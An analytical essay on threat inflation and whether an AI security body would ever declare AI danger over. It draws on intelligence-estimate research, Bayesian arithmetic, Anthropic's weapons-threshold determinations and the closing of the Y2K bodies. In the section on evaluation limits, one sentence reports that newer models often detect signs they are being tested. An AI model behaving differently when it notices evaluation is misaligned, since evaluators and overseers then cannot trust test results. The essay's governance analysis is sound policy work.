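A randomly selected group of officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They did slightly better than officials who had not read it, averaging 0.274 compared with 0.291 (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasts.

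The officials also tended to accept whatever statement they were asked about. Half of one group estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 percent for 244 of them. Jeffrey Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives and suggests that it may contribute to threat inflation.

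A tendency to believe false statements may lead officials to overstate a threat, but it can also lead them to understate one, depending on which statement they are asked to judge. Suppose the evidence on a foreign weapons programme is evenly balanced, so that the right answer is 50 percent. Officials with this bias might give a 55 percent chance that the country is building a bomb. They might also answer 55 percent if asked instead whether it has abandoned the bomb, which would leave at most 45 percent for building one.

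It therefore matters who chooses the question. People mostly ask security agencies about dangers, which would tilt the answers towards alarm. Team B looked for a case that Soviet aims were more threatening and found one, while the estimates of the mid-1960s started from the opposite assumption. The wording of a question would influence analysts less if they had to compare several possibilities, such as whether Iraq's tubes were meant for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

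Overconfidence also leads officials both to raise false alarms, when they are too sure that an attack is coming, and to stay silent, when they are too sure that it is not. About a third of the statements that the officials rated as 10 percent likely to be true were true. If those statements had predicted attacks, officials who dismissed them would have missed many attacks.

The survey measured quick personal guesses, whereas a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) takes weeks of argument. Studies of real intelligence work are more encouraging. Jeffrey Friedman cites research by David Mandel and Alan Barnes on 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat. Those analysts were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. He also cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American NIEs, which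 were very overconfident at first but improved over time. An organisation can apparently correct its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it.

Underconfident analysts can still exaggerate a danger. They might give a 70 percent chance to events that nearly always happen, and a 20 percent chance to events that happen only 5 percent of the time. If the public wants warnings only about dangers with at least a 10 percent chance, these analysts will warn about some that fall short of that. They will also make near-certain dangers look more doubtful than they are. Most of the officials in the survey should be less sure of themselves, but lower confidence would not reliably make them less alarming.

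The feeling of power may distort judgment more directly. The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing and 1,434 in the United States to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was developing nuclear weapons, or might be. Some participants read that their country was much stronger than the neighbour and had a 90 percent chance of stopping the nuclear programme by force. Others read that the two countries were evenly matched or, in the American experiment, that their own was much weaker. Everyone read that there was a 10 percent chance that the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons to attack, but those who led the stronger country felt more threatened.

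In the American experiment, leaders of the strong country rated the neighbour's intentions as slightly more aggressive than leaders of the weak country did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also much keener to attack, which was partly sensible because their attack was far more likely to succeed. Power does not explain why the errors in the table change direction either. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles in the mid-1960s, when its agencies were underestimating Soviet plans. It was also the most powerful country in the world in 2002, when its agencies overestimated the threat from Iraq.

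None of these biases is large enough to explain the missile gap by itself. A bias of five percentage points cannot explain a forecast of 150 launchers when there turned out to be four. An error that large required a wrong assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted and a forecast that multiplied its effect over several years. Overconfidence probably contributed by discouraging the agencies from questioning the assumption.

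Experiments published in 2018 by David Levari and colleagues are more relevant to what happens after a danger has shrunk. They showed people dots ranging from very blue to very purple and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. The same thing happened when people judged whether research proposals were ethical. It happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

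The participants had no government agency to defend and could not be blamed for a disaster, so people may keep finding threats simply because real ones have become scarce. This should be a bigger problem for a phrase like "heightened threat environment", which can cover almost anything, than for something with a fixed definition, such as a missile launcher. The Department of Homeland Security's constantly renewed bulletins, which covered developments too minor for an alert, may be an example.

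## Whether an AI security body would ever declare the danger over

An AI security body would have most of these reasons to keep warning, and some that the Cold War agencies lacked. A pessimist could combine them into an argument that such a body would never give an all-clear, an official finding that a danger has fallen far enough for exceptional measures to end:

1. The body holds much of the evidence in secret, so outsiders cannot easily show that the danger has fallen.
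2. Its special powers end when the danger does.
3. A mistaken all-clear could lead to a catastrophe, while another year of caution seems cheap.
4. Companies keep releasing new models, so any finding that AI is safe soon goes out of date.
5. The body therefore has a good reason to wait every year, and never gives the all-clear.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Rosenberg comes closest on the incentives, in a paper about China and climate change that does not discuss AI. She writes that officials can face much worse consequences for devoting too few resources to a threat than for devoting too many, and quotes two scholars' remark that "no one has such strong incentives to work to deflate threats". The ten main recommendations in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) include setting "triggers" for putting emergency plans into action, but none sets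 conditions for ending an emergency.

The claims about secrecy and powers are weaker for AI than they sound. AI companies hold much of the evidence and publish long reports on their own models, and outside researchers can test any model on sale. The American and British institutes have hardly any powers to lose. Both claims would be stronger under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let a security department issue shutdown orders with no end date.

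The steady arrival of new models is a more serious problem. Suppose companies release ten important models a year, all of them safe, and the body has a 95 percent chance of clearing each one. It will clear all ten in about 60 percent of years (0.95 to the tenth power). With 50 models a year, it will clear them all in about 8 percent of years.

Even so, "never" goes too far. A good reason to wait makes an all-clear unlikely in any one year, but not impossible.

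### What the body's warnings would be worth

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is still dangerous. The security body reports "unsafe" in every world where that is true, and also in 99 percent of the worlds where AI has become safe. When it reports "unsafe", the chance of danger becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3 percent

The report has barely moved the person's belief, although the body has never missed a real danger.

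If the danger has passed and an AI security body has a 1 percent chance of declaring it over at each yearly review, the expected wait for that declaration is 1/0.01, or 100 years. The chance that the body still hasn't made it is about 50 percent after 69 years and 37 percent after a century.

People would learn somewhat more from a long run of warnings than from a single one. After ten yearly reports of "unsafe", the chance of danger would be about 52.5 percent, and after a hundred it would be about 73 percent. These figures assume that the body reaches its judgment independently each year. If the same doubt or interest stops it from declaring the danger over every time, the later reports add almost no information.

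An all-clear from this body would be completely convincing, because it never gives one in an unsafe world. If the body gave the all-clear more readily, its warnings would be more informative, but it would sometimes clear an unsafe world. Suppose it clears half of the safe worlds each year and 1 percent of the unsafe ones. A warning then raises the chance of danger from 50 to about 66 percent, and the expected wait for an all-clear in a safe world falls to two years. But an all-clear leaves a 2 percent chance that the danger is still there. That would be an excellent result for most dangers, but many people would find it unacceptable if the danger were human extinction.

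### Hanson on a reflection that never ends

If the long reflection can't begin until the danger is declared over, it might never begin, and the economist Robin Hanson worries that once begun it might never end. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough that Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

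People who grew up under this regime would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the regime might "continue forever". Hanson also quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed to run a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

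A requirement for consensus can block a decision that nearly everyone favours. If 20 groups each hold a veto and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to end the regime, all 20 will agree only 12 percent of the time.

Hanson was not writing about security agencies. His groups can keep going if a rule makes stopping harder than continuing, even when they have no secret evidence and no budget to protect. An AI emergency could have such a rule too, if the restrictions stayed in force until somebody certified them unnecessary.

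Hanson's criticism is strongest against a plan to prevent every change that would be hard to reverse in practice. Toby Ord seems to want less than that. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that humanity could best reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints". But Ord also gives genetic improvement of human biology as an example of a step to postpone until people are confident about where they are heading. Many people would want that sooner, and somebody would have to stop them. *Long reflection* also suggests that security and reflection may not be separate stages. If so, the whole reflection should not have to wait for a single declaration that the danger is over.

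### Pressure to give good news

Officials may also be too eager to end an emergency. The US government's export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic suspended access to the two models on 12 June 2026 (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier, a program that screens users' requests, to block hacking attempts (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Access began to return on 1 July.

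The government lifted these restrictions after 18 days, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that governments never lift restrictions on AI. But the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, and Anthropic stood to lose a lot with each extra day. The department cleared two models with a new safeguard, which is much easier than declaring AI in general safe. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained why it had imposed the restrictions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 18 days was too long or too short.

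A body that always wants to reassure people is as uninformative as one that always warns. Suppose it gives the all-clear in 99 percent of safe worlds and 90 percent of unsafe ones. Its all-clear then raises the chance that AI is safe from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. The American testing centre, which answers to an administration that wants American AI to dominate, could plausibly end up closer to this than to the pessimist's picture. Whether it does depends on which mistake officials expect to be blamed for, as the earlier arithmetic on blame showed.

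### A danger that lasts

A security body that never declares the danger over may also be right. It is quite possible that AI will remain dangerous for a century, and if it does, an honest body should keep saying so. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it, and the methods for building dangerous systems will probably become cheaper and better known.

The pessimistic argument therefore shows only that people should learn little from a body's warnings if it would have issued them regardless of the danger. It isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. Someone who concluded that the danger had passed because officials kept warning about it would be making Team B's mistake in reverse.

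A lasting danger is not a good reason to keep emergency powers indefinitely, though. Governments deal with permanent dangers such as fire and disease mostly through ordinary laws, which legislators can debate and amend. An AI security body that expects the danger to last should be able to say which of its emergency powers ordinary laws could replace.

### When a danger "cannot be ruled out"

An honest body may be unable to certify that a model is safe. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean tests. Even then, they would know only how the model behaves in tests, and the British institute found that newer models often detect signs that they are being tested.

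Anthropic has had to deal with this problem in its safety policy. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the rule that the company applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A model needed stricter safeguards if its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reached a certain threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below that threshold.

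Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests. Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but wrote that "we could not rule out the need" for the safeguards and applied them as a precaution. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and described the risk as a novice terrorist making a much more destructive weapon.

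The rule is sensible, but it hides how likely a company thinks the danger is. Suppose a company applies the safeguards unless it thinks the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 5 percent. It will say it "cannot rule out" the danger whether it puts the chance at 6 percent or 90 percent.

Outsiders cannot tell from an AI security body's conclusion alone whether it is honestly unable to rule out a catastrophe or is inflating the threat. Suppose one body's tests cannot settle the question, while another body has privately concluded that the danger is over but wants to keep its powers. Both would report every year that they cannot rule out a catastrophe, so the report is no evidence of which kind of body wrote it. Outsiders would have to look at other things, such as whether the body says what evidence would change its mind and whether it ever rules anything out.

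A company can use a cautious rule and still sometimes rule out a danger, or at least find it unlikely. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed a higher threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, and later about Mythos 5.1.

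These findings still depend heavily on judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably did not cross the higher threshold. But it notes that the conclusion may rest on input from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also finds no sign that Anthropic asked any third party to check this part of its assessment, although outsiders had reviewed other risks.

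Companies also have the opposite incentive to a security body, because a finding of danger makes their product harder to sell. Anthropic's findings show that somebody can conclude a threshold has not been crossed, but not that an agency with emergency powers would do so. They also suggest that the 2025 precaution was reasonable. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations, reports that by 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed a similar threshold for known weapons.

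### Whether overstating is the cheaper error

Some people would argue that a security body should exaggerate the danger, because understating it would be much worse. Suppose restrictions on AI cost $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The restrictions are then worth keeping if they reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

This is a good argument for keeping the restrictions, but a poor one for exaggerating the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year and the restrictions would prevent it, officials can say so and still recommend them. If they say 20 percent instead, the public cannot tell when the chance has fallen below 0.1 percent, the point at which the restrictions should end. In the earlier example, even if the world were safe, the all-clear would take 100 years on average, at a total cost of $10 trillion.

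The argument also assumes that a false warning costs only money. Rosenberg describes the benefits and harms of appeals to fear more fully. Such appeals can unite the public, win support for measures against the threat and for loosely related policies, help politicians win elections, and influence foreign governments. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, for example, the Eisenhower administration got a large education bill through Congress by calling it the National Defense Education Act.

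But the unity may be brief. One study Rosenberg cites found that the boost to a president's approval can last as little as a week or two. Fear of a foreign enemy often leads to attacks on people at home who seem connected with that enemy. Such fear can also alienate allies who do not share it, provoke the adversary and crowd out goals that do not fit the threat.

The consequence of threat inflation that matters most for declaring the danger over is what Rosenberg calls entrapment. In 1947 President Truman described communism as a global threat, to persuade Congress to send aid to Greece and Turkey. His opponents then asked why he was not doing more for the Chinese Nationalists. To protect his plans for Europe, he had to approve money for the Nationalists in 1948, although he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole". When they lost anyway, his administration was blamed,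 and the memory of this later influenced President Johnson's decision to stay in Vietnam. A government that had told the public that AI might kill everyone would similarly struggle to announce that the danger had lessened.

Exaggerating a threat sometimes fails to produce the action it was meant to prompt. Rosenberg argues that decades of frightening messages about climate change have not produced matching legislation, partly because people who think a problem is overwhelming may give up. Overstating a threat can also hurt a politician, as when President Obama mocked Mitt Romney in a 2012 debate for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. Rosenberg thinks this was an exception, partly because Romney seemed to be understating the threat from terrorism. Her advice on China is to describe the threat "as accurately and narrowly as possible", which would suit an AI security body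 too. But she adds that even sincere and careful warnings can cause many of these harms.

### How the Y2K bodies closed

Official bodies set up to deal with a technological danger have closed on schedule at least once. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments feared that this "Y2K" problem would disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals. The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for it, and the date passed with only minor faults.

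The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, although one forecasting firm expected Y2K problems to peak in the middle of that year and some to last until 2003. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), predicted minor nuisances for the rest of the year but no major problems. The committee gave the all-clear without claiming that the risk was zero.

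The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had United Nations backing and World Bank money, planned to disband the next day. The president's council on Y2K stayed on to watch for leap-day trouble and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

The Information Coordination Center, which gathered reports of computer failures for the council, took longer to close. The White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) created the center and set no end date for it. Nextgov's *Year 2000 center closing shop* (2000) reported that it would close on 31 March, but in June Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000) reported that it would officially close at the end of that month. This is only one case, and the delay may have been only paperwork, but the center overran and, unlike the council, had no end date.

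These bodies had several advantages that an AI security body would lack. Everyone could see when 1 January 2000 had passed, and the problem did not return in a new form every few months. The coordination centre was also staffed partly by officials on loan from other agencies, who presumably had jobs to go back to when it closed.

The Senate committee did call protecting vital infrastructure from hackers and other attackers the "next major challenge", but it did not use this as a reason to stay open.

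Even after Y2K had passed, nobody could prove how large the danger had been. Some countries spent far less and seemed to do about as well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that many of them relied less on computers or had started later, when repairs were cheaper, but it conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines to fail, but by the end of 1999, after testing, they expected only 0.001 percent to fail. The Senate committee still thought the spending justified, because on the earlier evidence the risks of doing less had been "too dire". It was right to judge an honest overestimate by the evidence available at the time, though it was also judging a campaign it had helped to lead.

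### Remedies

The example of the Y2K bodies suggests that emergency measures should have an expiry date. This would work better for powers than for warnings. A company can turn its model back on when a shutdown order expires, but people learn little about the danger when a warning expires, as the American terrorism bulletins did. A law could discourage habitual renewal by requiring officials to publish new evidence and Congress to vote each time. A vote might fail for reasons unrelated to the danger, so the law should also provide a quick way to restore a power if the danger returns.

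Criteria fixed in advance would help more, because everyone would know what an all-clear requires before anyone has a stake in the result. Plans that set triggers for declaring an emergency should also set conditions for ending it. For a particular model, the condition might be that several independent teams have failed to make it do a specified dangerous thing after a specified amount of effort. Officials could meet such a condition, but they could probably never show that AI as a whole is safe.

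But whoever sets the criteria can change them. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), complains that the company also narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons, so that it now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Fewer models would cross a narrower threshold. Some changes will be improvements, like the agencies' new way of forecasting Soviet missiles in 1960, but outsiders will suspect any change that lowers the estimate. A body could avoid this suspicion by reporting its results under both the old and new criteria for a few years.

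Assessors whose budgets do not depend on their findings have a good but imperfect record. The Energy Department's specialists were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but their department still accepted the wrong conclusion about the nuclear programme. The State Department overestimated Soviet missiles even though it had no missile budget to protect. Independence removes only one reason for error. For AI, a government could at least separate the office that assesses the danger from the one that exercises emergency powers, and staff the second with people on loan.

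Publishing dissents takes little effort and would have helped readers of the public Iraq estimate, which left out how expert the dissenters were. An AI security body should therefore publish who dissents and why. It would have to keep some details secret, but usually not the probability that each side gives to the danger.

Scoring a security body's forecasts could reveal exaggeration long before anyone knew whether a catastrophe was coming. Suppose a body says that each of 20 incidents has a 20 percent chance of happening within a year. If it is right, about four should happen, and if the incidents are also independent, the chance that none will is only about 1 percent. A body that repeatedly forecast four and saw none would have to lower its estimates or explain itself. The International Y2K Cooperation Center did well by this standard, since from September 1999 it predicted few if any serious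 disruptions. A poor record on small incidents is a reason to doubt that a body can judge the chance of a catastrophe, although a good record does not prove that it can.

Rival estimates can also help, as long as the rivals do not all share the same bias. Team B showed why a government should not seek only a more alarming second opinion. It could instead ask one team to make the best case that the danger has fallen and another that it has not, give both the same secret evidence, and have someone with no stake in the outcome judge between them. The British and American institutes already partly check each other, and would do so better if both regularly published tests of the same American models.
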